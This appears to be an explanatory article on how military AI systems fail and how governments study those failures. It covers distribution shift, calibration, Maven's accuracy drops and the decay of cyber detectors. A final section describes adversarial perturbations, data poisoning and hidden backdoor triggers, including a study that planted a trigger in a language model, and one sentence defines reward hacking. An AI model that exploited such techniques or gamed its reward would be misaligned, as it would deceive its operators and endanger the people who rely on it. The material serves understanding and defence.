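# Government studies of military AI failures

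## Who studies military AI failures and what they can see

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find objects in imagery, steer uncrewed aircraft, predict when parts will break and summarize documents. Published work on how these systems fail is scattered among accident boards, test offices, government auditors, advisory panels, contract researchers and think tanks. Most of it is American, probably in part because US law requires several of these bodies to report.

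The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War) defines AI broadly, as machines doing tasks that would normally take human intelligence. It calls each specific scenario in which it employs AI a "use case". *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, gives a total of 378 use cases as of February 2026, a figure GAO got from Pentagon officials. GAO's example of a use case is Maven, a project begun in 2017 that detects and identifies objects in imagery and video so that analysts know where to look. Other use cases can be much smaller, so the total is a poor guide to how heavily the forces depend on any one system. Government Executive (2026) reported that 56 federal agencies listed 3,611 use cases in their inventories for 2025, about twice the 1,757 of the year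 before. Those agencies must file an inventory, but the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are not required to.

### Basic terms

The older kind of AI consists of rules that programmers wrote down. In the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for government test teams, the department puts expert systems and spelling checkers in this group and regards them as "just software", which ordinary software testing can handle. Most of the manual concerns machine learning, where nobody writes the procedure. Developers take a model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, run many examples through it, and adjust the parameters when the output is wrong. The examples are the training data. For recognizing objects, people usually label each example beforehand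 ("truck", "launcher"), and training goes on until the model's labels mostly match theirs. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and a tester cannot read off from any of them why the model took a truck for a launcher. (A model in this sense is a different thing from the models that make up a simulation.)

Reinforcement learning does not use labels. The model makes a series of choices in a changing, usually simulated environment and receives a numerical reward based on how well it reached its goal. Over many attempts, training favors the choices that led to high rewards. The department lists vehicle navigation, electronic warfare and automated defensive weapons among the applications. The method is prone to reward hacking, in which the model learns a way to earn the reward that does not accomplish what its designers wanted.

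Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learn to produce text from an enormous collection of documents. People use them for tasks that nobody specifically trained them to do, so a tester has to find out which tasks a model is reliable for, as well as how well it performs any one of them.

AI also differs from autonomy, although people confuse the two in casual discussion. Autonomy means that people have delegated a task to a machine, and AI is one way for the machine to do it. A naval gun that fires on incoming missiles by fixed rules is autonomous but uses no machine learning. A program that translates intercepted messages for an analyst may depend entirely on machine learning and have almost no autonomy.

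### What counts as a failure

*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, defines a failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or a system's inability to do what its designers meant it to do. Besides bugs, the causes it lists include operators' mistakes, a poor fit between person and machine, lost communications, tampering in the supply chain, jamming, decoys, and battlefield situations that nobody foresaw. Perceived failures matter because a crew that wrongly believes its weapon has malfunctioned may switch it off, and the loss to the mission is then the same as if it had broken. The definition may change, because President Trump ordered updates to Pentagon policy in a June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security (Edwards 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*).

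This definition is hard to apply to learned systems. Suppose a developer delivers a detector that finds 90 launchers in every 100, as the contract required. None of the ten misses is plainly a failure to perform as designed. A more useful approach is to ask about failure modes, the particular ways the system can go wrong, and whether the errors cluster. Ten misses scattered at random are tolerable for many purposes, but if the ten are all the launchers parked under snow, the system has no value in winter.

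The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon also explains why studies of AI failure keep returning to weapons that contain no machine learning. The department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator can override it. The definition does not depend on how the software was developed, so an air-defense battery that follows decades-old rules qualifies if it selects its own targets. The department separately defines semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and counts many fire-and-forget homing missiles among them.

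Crews have fought with automated weapons for decades. Operators of these older systems face much the same problem as operators of learned systems, since both must decide whether to believe the machine, often within seconds. The older cases are good evidence about that decision but weaker evidence about models. When a rule-based system misclassifies an aircraft, an engineer can in principle find and read the rule responsible, but a trained model contains no such rule.

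### From data to mission

Consider a system that searches drone video for mobile missile launchers. The example is invented, but its parts are typical.

Building a model that recognizes launchers starts with collecting and labeling thousands of images of launchers and other vehicles. If most of the launcher images come from summer exercises, or from one camera at one altitude, the collection has gaps that no later step repairs. Labelers also make mistakes, and if they repeatedly mark a tanker truck as a launcher, the model learns that error.

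A machine learning model's errors are hard to map. An aircraft has a performance envelope, a range of speeds, altitudes and weather within which its behavior changes smoothly, and engineers know from physics to expect trouble near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense guidebook warns testers that machine learning has no equivalent theory. A very small change in the input can produce a sharply different output, a property testers call brittleness, and failures can occur anywhere in the range of conditions, not just at its edges. A test plan that samples a few conditions and assumes smooth behavior between them will make the model look more predictable than it is. The department therefore wants testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately and to search deliberately for the worst cases.

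Then engineers install the model in a larger system. The drone's camera may compress its video more heavily than the training images were compressed, the radio link may drop frames, and the software that converts image positions to map coordinates may be off by a hundred meters. Any of these faults can spoil the result even when the model performs exactly as it did in the laboratory.

The operator sees the model's output as a box on a screen, perhaps with a confidence score. If the model finds 90% of launchers and wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles, and the search area holds 10 launchers and 10,000 other vehicles, the operator receives 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. The developer can truthfully report that the model classifies 99% of vehicles correctly, even though more than nine in ten alerts are false. Whether the system helps depends on what the screen shows, how much time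 the operator has, and whether the operator has been trained to doubt the alerts.

The last link is the mission. Even a correct detection that has been properly checked can lead to a bad strike if the launcher has driven off or the records about the building beside it are wrong. An enemy who knows about the system will also try to fool it.

*Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a briefing from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), describes four levels of testing that roughly follow this chain. Testers examine the model with its data, then the model inside a system, then the people using it, and finally all of these together on representative missions against realistic adversaries. *Artificial Intelligence and War*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, offers a shorter scheme in which errors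 generally come from the training database, the algorithm, or the user's reading of the result. This scheme is easy to remember, but it has no obvious category for failures caused by compressed video or a misplaced coordinate.

### Who can see which part of the chain

Accident boards come closest to seeing the whole of a failure, but each examines only one event. US Air Force practice is the best documented. *Air Force Safety and Mishap Investigations* (2025), a fact sheet from Air Combat Command, which flies most of the service's fighters, defines a Class A mishap as one that causes at least $2.5 million in damage, destroys an aircraft, kills someone or leaves someone with a permanent total disability. Within days the command convenes a safety investigation board of officers, enlisted airmen and technical experts. They spend the first week to ten days gathering data at the crash site and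 interviewing witnesses, then about two weeks on findings and recommendations, and report after roughly thirty days. An accident investigation board, managed by lawyers, receives the factual half of their report and publishes its own. One crash cannot show how often the same fault occurs, and the thresholds leave out failures that cause little harm. A detector that overlooks a launcher damages nothing and may injure nobody, so that failure would not by itself lead to an investigation by a board.

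Operational testers watch ordinary troops use a system in realistic conditions after the developer has tested it, so they are well placed to observe the operator and the mission. In the Pentagon, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees this work and must by law report every year. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the acting director acknowledges that surveys are often the only way to gauge operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, and that live tests cannot cover every combat scenario, so testers simulate some of them. The report is organized by weapon program, from the F-35 fighter to a detector for chemical agents. A finding about one AI component therefore appears in the entry for a larger weapon, and a tool that a headquarters bought quickly from a software company may have no entry.

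Auditors work from documents, interviews and questionnaires. GAO surveyed ten officials about ten AI projects for its October 2026 report, and six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). These answers show that project teams knew of risks, but not how often anything went wrong. The Pentagon also has its own auditor, the inspector general, whose reports are sometimes published with passages blacked out. One of its reports, DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's...* (2025), covers how the AI office governs and buys AI. This focus is typical of audits, which are good at checking whether an organization did what it promised but seldom examine the models themselves.

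Advisory panels bring specialists together for about a year and then make recommendations. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the Air Force, recommended that the service appoint a general or a civilian of equal rank as its champion for AI testing. Such recommendations are useful evidence of what experienced people think is missing, but they describe few particular failures.

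Contract researchers can run their own experiments. RAND, a nonprofit institute that does much of its work for the US government, published a five-volume series, *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, on cybersecurity, predictive maintenance, wargames and mission planning, which the researchers chose to show different kinds of limit. In the maintenance volume, Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques (2024) advised the Air Force to use AI to analyze how parts fail, but not to decide which spares go from which depot to which base, because dividing the failure records among so many places would leave too few in each for an algorithm to learn from. In the mission planning volume, Scholl, Briggs and colleagues (2024) urged the service to make its existing simulations compatible with AI software. Both volumes examine what AI could or could not do for the Air Force rather than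 what fielded systems have done.

Think tanks have the least access to the equipment and the most freedom to publish. They rely on interviews, official papers and open sources. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviews recently proposed uses of decision-support systems, which sort information or suggest actions but leave the decision to a person. It also recommends precautions for commanders. A review of proposals can identify likely failure modes before anyone has been hurt, but it cannot confirm that they occur.

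### What stays unpublished

Some of the best evidence is deliberately kept secret. Air Force safety boards promise witnesses confidentiality, and the testimony given under that promise never leaves the service, nor does the record of the boards' deliberations. Even the accident board that publishes the official account does not receive them. According to Kirtland Air Force Base, home of the Air Force Safety Center, witnesses and investigators speak openly when nobody can use their words for discipline or publicity. The law on aircraft accident reports, *10 USC 2254*, requires the services to disclose certain accident information on request but exempts safety investigations. This arrangement is defensible and may well prevent crashes, but it means that the frankest discussion of why a crew trusted or distrusted a machine is the part outside readers are least likely to see.

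That law also covers only aircraft accidents. Strikes that kill civilians fall outside it, whether or not software played a part. One example is the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which the Pentagon is investigating. Rules for using AI in combat can be just as hard to obtain. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report published by NDTV, describes a revised targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine has a new chapter on AI and is unclassified, but the only public edition dates from 2018. Without the current rules, outsiders cannot easily tell whether an error happened because a crew ignored procedure or because the procedure itself was flawed.

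When official accounts are missing or late, the manufacturer's account takes their place. On April 6, 2026, a YFQ-42A, a semi-autonomous jet that General Atomics is developing to fly alongside crewed fighters, crashed shortly after takeoff. Ryan reported in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* that the company found the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and center of gravity. The company's president told Aviation Week, in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, that the autopilot was a new design. This explanation is specific and plausible, but it comes from the firm that built the aircraft and wants to sell more of them. It also does not settle whether a learned component contributed to the crash or the cause was an ordinary software fault.

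These gaps skew the public record toward crashes and away from less visible errors, such as a launcher that nobody noticed or a false alert that wasted a patrol's afternoon. The record also covers large weapon programs better than software that staffs adopted recently. The 378 use cases come without a public list, hours of use or number of errors, so nobody outside can compute a failure rate, and a system with no published failures may be reliable or merely unexamined. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI*, from a law and policy institute at New York University, goes further and finds "minimal transparency" even about which types of system the Pentagon is adopting.

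Secrecy explains only some of the gaps, because some failures are never recorded. In a separate review of AI purchasing, officials at the Department of Defense and three other agencies told GAO that their policies did not require them to collect lessons learned. If a contract omits a testing requirement and the product then performs poorly, the office that bought it may remember why, but auditors and other offices buying similar products have no record to consult.

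## Failures when field conditions differ from the training data

In December 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer on the Air Force staff, publicly described a recent test in which an experimental target-recognition program failed. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles. The program was right about 25% of the time, while its confidence scores implied a rate of 90%.

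Engineers call the underlying problem distribution shift, meaning that the data a model receives in use differ from the data it was trained and tested on. During training, a model can learn any pattern that helps it match the labels. A missile seen from the side has a long body, a nose and a shadow stretched along the ground, but from above it looks like a thin strip. A person who knows the missile's three-dimensional shape can connect the two views, but a model trained only on side views has learned patterns that may not appear in the overhead image.

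Ordinary laboratory testing tends to hide this problem. Developers usually set aside part of their image collection and test the model on it after training. Those images are new to the model, but they come from the same sensor at the same angle, so a high score shows only that the model works on images like those it was trained on.

In Simpson's example, the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it is unclear from his account which change caused the failure. Defense One does not report how many images the testers used, or whether the 25% figure reflects missed missiles, wrong labels or both. Later retellings have also made the trial sound more like combat than it was. In 2026 Air Force Times wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but the original article describes only a test with a second sensor.

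### Confidence and calibration

Simpson considered the low accuracy less worrying than the program being, as he put it, "confidently wrong". The technical term for what went wrong is calibration, the match between a model's confidence scores and how often it is right. A model is calibrated if, for every score p,

P(correct | score = p) = p.

Nine in ten of the detections that a system scores at 90% should be correct. Testers check this by grouping detections by score and comparing each group's average score with the share that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of detections in each group. If all the scores in Simpson's trial were close to 90%, the error was about 65 percentage points.

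If a crew receives 200 detections from such a program, all scored around 90%, it will expect about 20 mistakes and get 150. If the crew double-checks only detections scored under 80%, it will check none of them. A program that was also right 25% of the time but gave scores of 25% would be no better at finding missiles, but the crew would know to check every alert.

The scores can stay high on unfamiliar images because a typical classifier divides a total of 100% among the labels it has. If the only labels are "missile" and "truck", a picture of a haystack that fits "missile" much better than "truck" will get a high score for "missile". The score compares the labels with each other and does not measure how much the picture resembles anything in the training data.

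Alalawi (2026) observes in *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks* that people who run network-intrusion detectors often make the same mistake of reading scores as probabilities when nobody has checked the calibration.

### What can change

A model can meet unfamiliar data for several reasons, and the right repair depends on the reason. The documentation for DataEval, an open-source toolkit for checking datasets that the Pentagon's AI office has funded, sets out the standard classification. Write X for the input, such as an image, and Y for the correct label. The data then follow a joint distribution

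P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X),

and any part of it can change between training and use.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but their correct labels do not. DataEval's *Distribution Shift* gives the example of a vehicle detector trained mostly on clear daytime images and then used in heavy fog. A truck in fog should still be labeled a truck, but few of the training images show fog. The change of angle in Simpson's trial was also a covariate shift.

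In label shift, objects look the same as they did in the training data but appear in different proportions. This can make a system useless even if the model distinguishes objects as well as before. In the previous section's hypothetical search area, where launchers were rare, more than nine in ten of the detector's alerts were false. On a test set with equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles, about 99% of the same detector's alerts would be correct. Confidence scores that were well calibrated on that test set would be badly wrong in the search area.

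Concept drift occurs when the correct label for the same input changes. An enemy may field a new vehicle that resembles an old one but belongs in another category. Attackers may start using a legitimate network administration tool, so traffic that was once harmless is now a sign of intrusion.

Real changes often combine all three types. A move from a desert exercise to a war in a northern winter brings new backgrounds, a different mix of vehicles and new enemy equipment. The classification is still useful because each type needs a different fix. More foggy images help with fog, a different alert threshold helps when targets become rarer, and only new labels help when the meaning of the data has changed.

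### Cyber defense and the shelf life of a model

Network defense is a good place to study distribution shift because the data come with dates and attackers keep changing their methods. RAND's January 2024 volume on cybersecurity for the Air Force, by Joshua Steier, Erik Van Hegewald and colleagues, covers two common uses of AI, detecting intrusions in network traffic and identifying malware. The researchers concluded that the datasets for both uses suffer from distribution shift, and that analysts can detect the shift more easily in some datasets than in others.

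The study's main recommendation is to run "dataset segmentation tests" on any AI-based cybersecurity system. Analysts usually test a detector by shuffling all the records and holding some back, which puts examples of the same attack campaign in both the training and test data. To test for change over time, an analyst divides the records by date, trains the detector on an early segment and tests it on each later one. A second detector trained on the later data is a useful control. If it also does badly, the cause may be that the later attacks are harder to detect, not that the first detector is out of date.

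The results give an estimate of the data decay rate, and from that an estimate of the model's shelf life, the time before its owners must retrain it completely. A simple version of the calculation assumes that performance falls by a constant proportion each month:

A(t) = A₀e^(−λt),

where A₀ is the detection rate at the start and λ is the decay rate. If a detector starts by catching 95% of attacks, loses 2% of its performance a month, and is not worth running below 80%, its shelf life is ln(0.95/0.80)/0.02, or a little under nine months. These numbers are invented. The assumption of smooth decay is also generous, since a new attack tool can make a detector useless overnight, and no trend in past data will give the date.

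RAND's researchers also concluded that the recency of data matters as well as its quality. If only the last year's records are useful, ten years of archives do not help much, and the amount of recent data limits how good the detector can become. The researchers addressed their advice mainly to headquarters and other large organizations with the computing power to update such systems regularly, and a small unit with a laptop and a poor connection would have trouble following it.

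Segmentation tests need dated records, a weak point of older public collections. *BODMAS*, a malware collection from 2021, holds 57,293 malicious and 77,142 harmless programs. *BODMAS* reports that most existing collections contained malware from 2017 to 2019, which limited research on how detectors age.

Newer tests show that the problem persists. Help Net Security's *Malware detectors trained on one dataset often stumble on another* (April 2026) reports that detectors built for six public collections of Windows programs often performed poorly on a collection they weren't trained on. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested detectors on network traffic from a later period than their training data. With the alert threshold unchanged, the detection rate fell to 8%. The better detectors still tended to score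 attacks higher than normal traffic. Their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless connection, was 0.84 to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. Resetting the threshold would therefore recover some of the loss.

Two of their other tests went worse. In one, every detector missed all the attacks from families absent from the training data. Yet the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are real, was above 0.998, because nearly all the records were normal traffic and labeling everything as normal was nearly always right. A manager who saw only that score would think the detector was almost perfect. In the other test, the researchers trained a detector on a 2017 dataset and tested it on a 2018 one. Its F1 score dropped from 0.965 to 0.606 and its AUC to 0.53, which means it ranked attacks above normal traffic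 barely more often than chance, and changing the alert threshold would not fix that. These are public research datasets, not military networks, so the exact figures will not carry over to an Air Force headquarters.

### Detecting a shift before it does damage

Segmentation tests look backwards. To notice a change as it happens, an analyst can compare incoming data with the training data, and RAND recommended well-known statistical tests for this, naming the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. It works on one measurement at a time, such as the number of bytes each connection sends. For each sample, let F(x) be the share of values at or below x. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

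D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|.

Suppose an analyst draws 1,000 connections from the training data and 1,000 from last week. In the training sample, 62% of connections sent 10 kilobytes or less; last week 53% did. If that is the largest gap between the two cumulative curves, D is 0.09. For samples of this size, the 5% threshold is about 1.36 × √(2,000/1,000,000), or 0.061. If both samples came from the same source, D would exceed that only about one time in twenty, so the analyst has good reason to think the traffic has changed.

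A change that the test detects may not matter. With 100,000 connections in each sample, the threshold falls to about 0.006, and the test will flag differences far too small to affect the detector. An analyst who checks forty measurements at the 5% level should also expect about two false alarms even if nothing has changed, unless they set a stricter level for each. The test can also miss changes. DataEval notes that it is less sensitive to the extremes of a distribution, where rare weather and rare targets are found, and recommends the Anderson-Darling test for those. Concept drift may leave the inputs unchanged, and then no comparison of inputs will reveal it.

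Changes are harder to detect in images, because thousands of measurements matter in combination. One approach is to train a second model to tell old images from new ones. If it does no better than guessing, the two sets are probably alike, and if it succeeds nearly every time, something has changed.

Another approach is to monitor the model's confidence scores and raise an alarm when they become less certain than they were in testing. This avoids alarms over harmless changes, such as slightly different lighting that doesn't affect the model's predictions. But DataEval's documentation warns that it misses cases where the predictions are wrong and confidence stays high. That happened in Simpson's trial, where scores were still around 90%, so such an alarm might never have gone off.

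### Spare parts and the shift from peace to war

Distribution shift also affects models that don't process images. When Air Force flying units deploy, they take a package of spare parts meant to last 30 days. The software used to choose those parts dates from the 1970s. According to Aerospace & Defense Technology's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Predictive Maintenance* (2024), a summary of RAND's research, the software predicts how many of each part will fail, estimates the resulting shortages, and lists the parts to buy to keep the most aircraft flying for a given budget.

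For the first step, the software assumes that failures follow a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting independent events that happen at a steady average rate. If a part fails on average λ times in 30 days, the chance of exactly k failures is

P(k) = λᵏe^(−λ)/k!.

RAND researchers compared the existing method of predicting part failures with several machine learning models, using historical records for the A-10C attack aircraft. The existing method predicted the failures of many parts poorly. The AI model predicted them better and was much more cost-effective as a result. However, updating the existing method with data made it perform nearly as well as the AI model, which suggests that much of the gain came from the data and comparatively little from machine learning.

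These records come mostly from peacetime. In a simplified example, a part fails twice a month on average and a unit's package holds four spares. By the Poisson formula, the unit runs short in about 5% of months. If heavier flying in war doubles the failure rate, it runs short in about 37%. An AI model trained on the same records has the same weakness. RAND's researchers concluded that AI cannot make up for the lack of wartime data and is poor at estimating very rare failures, which war might make more common. They suggested adjusting the model to overpredict for such parts, in effect buying extra spares as insurance. They also saw an advantage for AI in a long war, because the Air Force could retrain a model regularly during the fighting.

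Even the peacetime data were hard to get. Staff had to work through drop-down lists and nested menus by hand to extract records from the maintenance databases, then clean them. RAND judged AI practical only as a proof of concept until the service automates this work. GAO's *Military Readiness*, from December 2022, found that the Pentagon had told the services to adopt predictive maintenance 20 years earlier, that they had made limited progress until recently, and that there were no firm plans to measure results. Without such measurement, the services will not notice when a model's predictions become outdated.

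In a thesis held by the US Military Academy at West Point, Semmel (2026) simulated maintenance decisions using forecasts of varying accuracy and found that performance gains tapered off once the forecasts were moderately accurate. If that holds outside a simulation, keeping a model up to date may be more useful than making it slightly more accurate.

### Maven in desert, jungle and snow

Maven has moved between environments more often than any other American military AI system on public record. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, a week after combat trials began in the Middle East in late 2017, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80% accuracy. But *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that the software labeled clouds as flying school buses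 in tests during operations in Somalia in 2017, and that it labeled trees as people and rocks as buildings in Afghanistan in 2018.

The book's clearest evidence of distribution shift is that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine the models had trouble with snow, and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Nobody can collect all the right data beforehand. Before the invasion, for example, there were few tanks without turrets to photograph, but afterwards it was important to tell them from working ones to avoid wasting ammunition.

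In 2024, Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose figure fell below 30% in snow. According to the news platform Nordot's summary of the report, the technology was improving but still had a long way to go.

These percentages are not directly comparable because they cover different objects, sensors and years. "Accuracy" may also mean either the share of real objects that the software found or the share of its labels that were right. The drops within a single account, from Afghanistan to the Philippines or from clear weather to snow, are more informative than any one percentage. A count of false alerts is more informative still because it shows how much work a system creates. According to Manson's book, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometer long after it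 went into use in Ukraine. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometers would produce 1,000 incorrect detections, and an analyst who spent 20 seconds on each would need more than five hours to dismiss them.

There are still good reasons to use Maven. The same book describes a drone strike that American forces were about to launch when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to spot him. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. A system that misses more than a careful analyst does can still save lives if somebody checks its output and it catches what a tired analyst would catch too late.

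Public figures from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern speed and scale. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) reports that US forces used the Maven Smart System, the software through which staffs see Maven's detections, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, and estimates that the system has about 80,000 users. It describes how people review and confirm the labels, but gives no error rate. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that the software tells objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". Outsiders cannot tell whether the 2024 gap between soldiers and software has closed. It may well have, given how much image recognition has improved in general, but a better model trained on desert images would still lack enough jungle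 images.

Some specialists think the worry about the technology is out of date. *Sensing the Threat* (2026), by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, argues that computer vision has matured and that American intelligence and defense institutions are lagging behind. It cites two proven uses, detecting changes against a known baseline and monitoring objects persistently. The argument is stronger for an agency that has watched the same airfield for years, because it has plenty of pictures of the site in every season and the conditions of use are close to those of training. It is weaker for a force that arrives somewhere new and needs to find vehicles it has rarely photographed.

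### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to collect more data. *Point, click, destroy* reports that training one of Maven's algorithms might take 10,000 accurately labeled images. When the project's staff tried to build a model to hunt submarines, they found that the Navy wiped the hard drives on its P-8 patrol aircraft after every mission. The Navy gave up the data after some resistance, and the team added hundreds of thousands of inputs from cameras on boats, ports and warships. The Pentagon could therefore fix part of the shortage by keeping data it routinely deletes.

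Gaps in military training data can be harder to fill than gaps in civilian data. Makers of driverless cars can send out more cars to collect more data, but the Air Force cannot photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle whenever it likes. Defense One reported that militaries may have a great deal of overhead imagery and very little of anything else. Even a large collection can miss the conditions a model will meet, and more overhead imagery would not have helped a model that failed on side views.

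Developers can fill some gaps with synthetic data, meaning images or records that software generates. In network defense, *Generative Active Adaptation for Drifting and Imbalanced Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) combined generated records with a method for choosing which new records are worth labeling by hand. The overall F1 score rose from 0.60 to 0.86. Scores for three rare kinds of attack that the detector had almost completely missed rose to 0.30, 0.50 and 0.71. A score of 0.30 would still leave a defender with many missed attacks, false alarms or both. Synthetic images also raise the question of how well a simulation matches reality, which a later section covers.

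Retraining on fresh data deals with change more directly. May Casterline, a data scientist at Nvidia who co-chaired the National Academies study of AI testing for the Air Force, told Federal News Network that AI constantly needs retraining on what it encounters in the field, and that testing has to keep pace. The Pentagon usually tests a weapon at fixed milestones and then hands it over. A retrained model can lose abilities that the old one had, so a model updated for snow needs another test on sand if the unit might go back to the desert.

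The Army and the NGA have tested a way to train models during an operation. Defense Daily's *NGA, Army Unit Test AI-Based System For Locating And Identifying Objects* describes a prototype called GAMBLER, which trains models on imagery from small drones and sends the detections to soldiers' handheld devices. The agency and the 18th Airborne Corps called the test a success. Such a tool could shorten the time needed to adapt a model to new conditions from months to perhaps days.

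Retraining requires images with labels that somebody knows to be right, and these are scarce in a war because nobody may be able to visit the place and check. Only the errors that people notice become training examples, so a launcher that everyone overlooked is left out. Retraining on whatever the unit happens to confirm could therefore raise measured accuracy without closing the model's worst gaps.

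If a model still ranks cases well after conditions change, as it partly did in the 2026 test on later network traffic, adjusting the alert threshold and recalibrating the scores takes much less work than retraining. Like retraining, this requires some labeled data from the new conditions. Recalibrating on the original test set would not have helped in Simpson's trial, because the program was already doing well on that set.

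A commander can also restrict where a system operates, or have it withhold an answer on images unlike its training data. Ukrainian drone makers told Military Times that they always leave the final decision to strike to a human operator, Air Force Times reported. These precautions sacrifice some speed, and human approval depends on an operator who has time to disagree with the machine and is willing to do so.

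In *Known Unknowns*, a 2021 UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) report on data problems in military autonomous systems, Arthur Holland Michel argued that harsh conditions, enemy action and constant change make mismatches between expected and actual data unavoidable in war. Commanders can therefore foresee that an autonomous system will sometimes fail for this reason, but not the particular failure or its consequences. This makes it harder to decide who is responsible for a mistake such as taking a farm vehicle for a launcher. Nobody intended the mistake and perhaps nobody could have predicted it, but the people who sent the system into unfamiliar country knew that some mistake was likely. Michel argued from principle and did not measure how often such failures occur. His argument applies most strongly to systems that act without a person checking each target, because a mismatch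 in those systems can cause a strike rather than a false alert on an analyst's screen.

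## Failures caused by deliberate deception

An enemy that knows a force relies on AI can deliberately create unfamiliar conditions. It can change what a sensor detects, corrupt a model's training data, or hide a trigger in the model before its owner receives it. Researchers have made all of these attacks work in the laboratory, but they disagree about how much would work against an army in the field.

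### How opponents make a model err

Some of the patterns that a model learns from its training images mean nothing to a person, and an adversarial attack exploits them. Given a model f that classifies an image x correctly, the attacker looks for a small change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x),

although a person would give both images the same label. DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, cited a stop sign that researchers had visibly altered. A person could still read it, but the model took it for a 45 mph speed limit. Matt Turek, a senior official at the agency, described a military equivalent, a sticker that makes an algorithm take a tank for a school bus, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

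An intruder in the computer network can add noise to the image file and so control every pixel. Without that access, an attacker has to put a pattern on a physical object, and the pattern must still work after printing, in sunlight, and at varying distances and camera angles.

In data poisoning, an attacker plants altered or mislabeled examples where developers will collect training data, and the model learns the attacker's error. Often the aim is to create a backdoor, also called a trojan, which leaves the model behaving normally until a particular trigger appears. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, from IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. An attacker could teach it to treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian. Ordinary tests will not reveal this unless someone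 in the test images is wearing the patch.

ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic, which found that just 250 documents planted in its training data could make a language model of any size produce gibberish whenever a trigger word appeared. Gibberish is obvious, so the study is better evidence that triggers are easy to plant than that subtle sabotage would succeed.

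### RAND's case for a smaller danger

A report from Harvard's Belfer Center listed the military among the five areas most immediately affected by attacks on AI. By contrast, RAND researchers Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, judged that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic papers imply. Such attacks require a lot of knowledge and are hard to deliver, and an enemy often has cheaper methods that work better.

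In the scenario, Blue, the US military, is looking for a valuable asset that belongs to Red, and Red wants it to go unnoticed. Blue searches with cameras, synthetic aperture radar (which builds images from radar echoes), and intercepted communications. It has too few analysts to watch every feed, so AI searches them, software combines the detections, and people check only the positive ones.

The researchers assumed that Red could not get into Blue's networks, since an intruder there could do more destructive things than alter pixels. They also left out decoys, partly for lack of time and partly because their sponsor preferred it. This omission is serious because decoys would overwhelm the few people who check the alerts, the scarcest resource in the scenario, and Red would not need to hide anything.

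To measure what an attacker gains from knowing the defender's model, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a public collection of tiny pictures of things such as cars, dogs and ships. It labeled 73% of clean images correctly. Attacks designed with a perfect copy of the model cut that to 8%, and attacks designed without access to the model, its architecture or its training data still cut it to 18%. This seems to conflict with the claim that attackers are held back by how much they need to know. The researchers suggested that the pictures were so alike that the attacker could easily build a close substitute for the defender's model. The attacker could also change every pixel, which is impossible with a physical object such as a truck.

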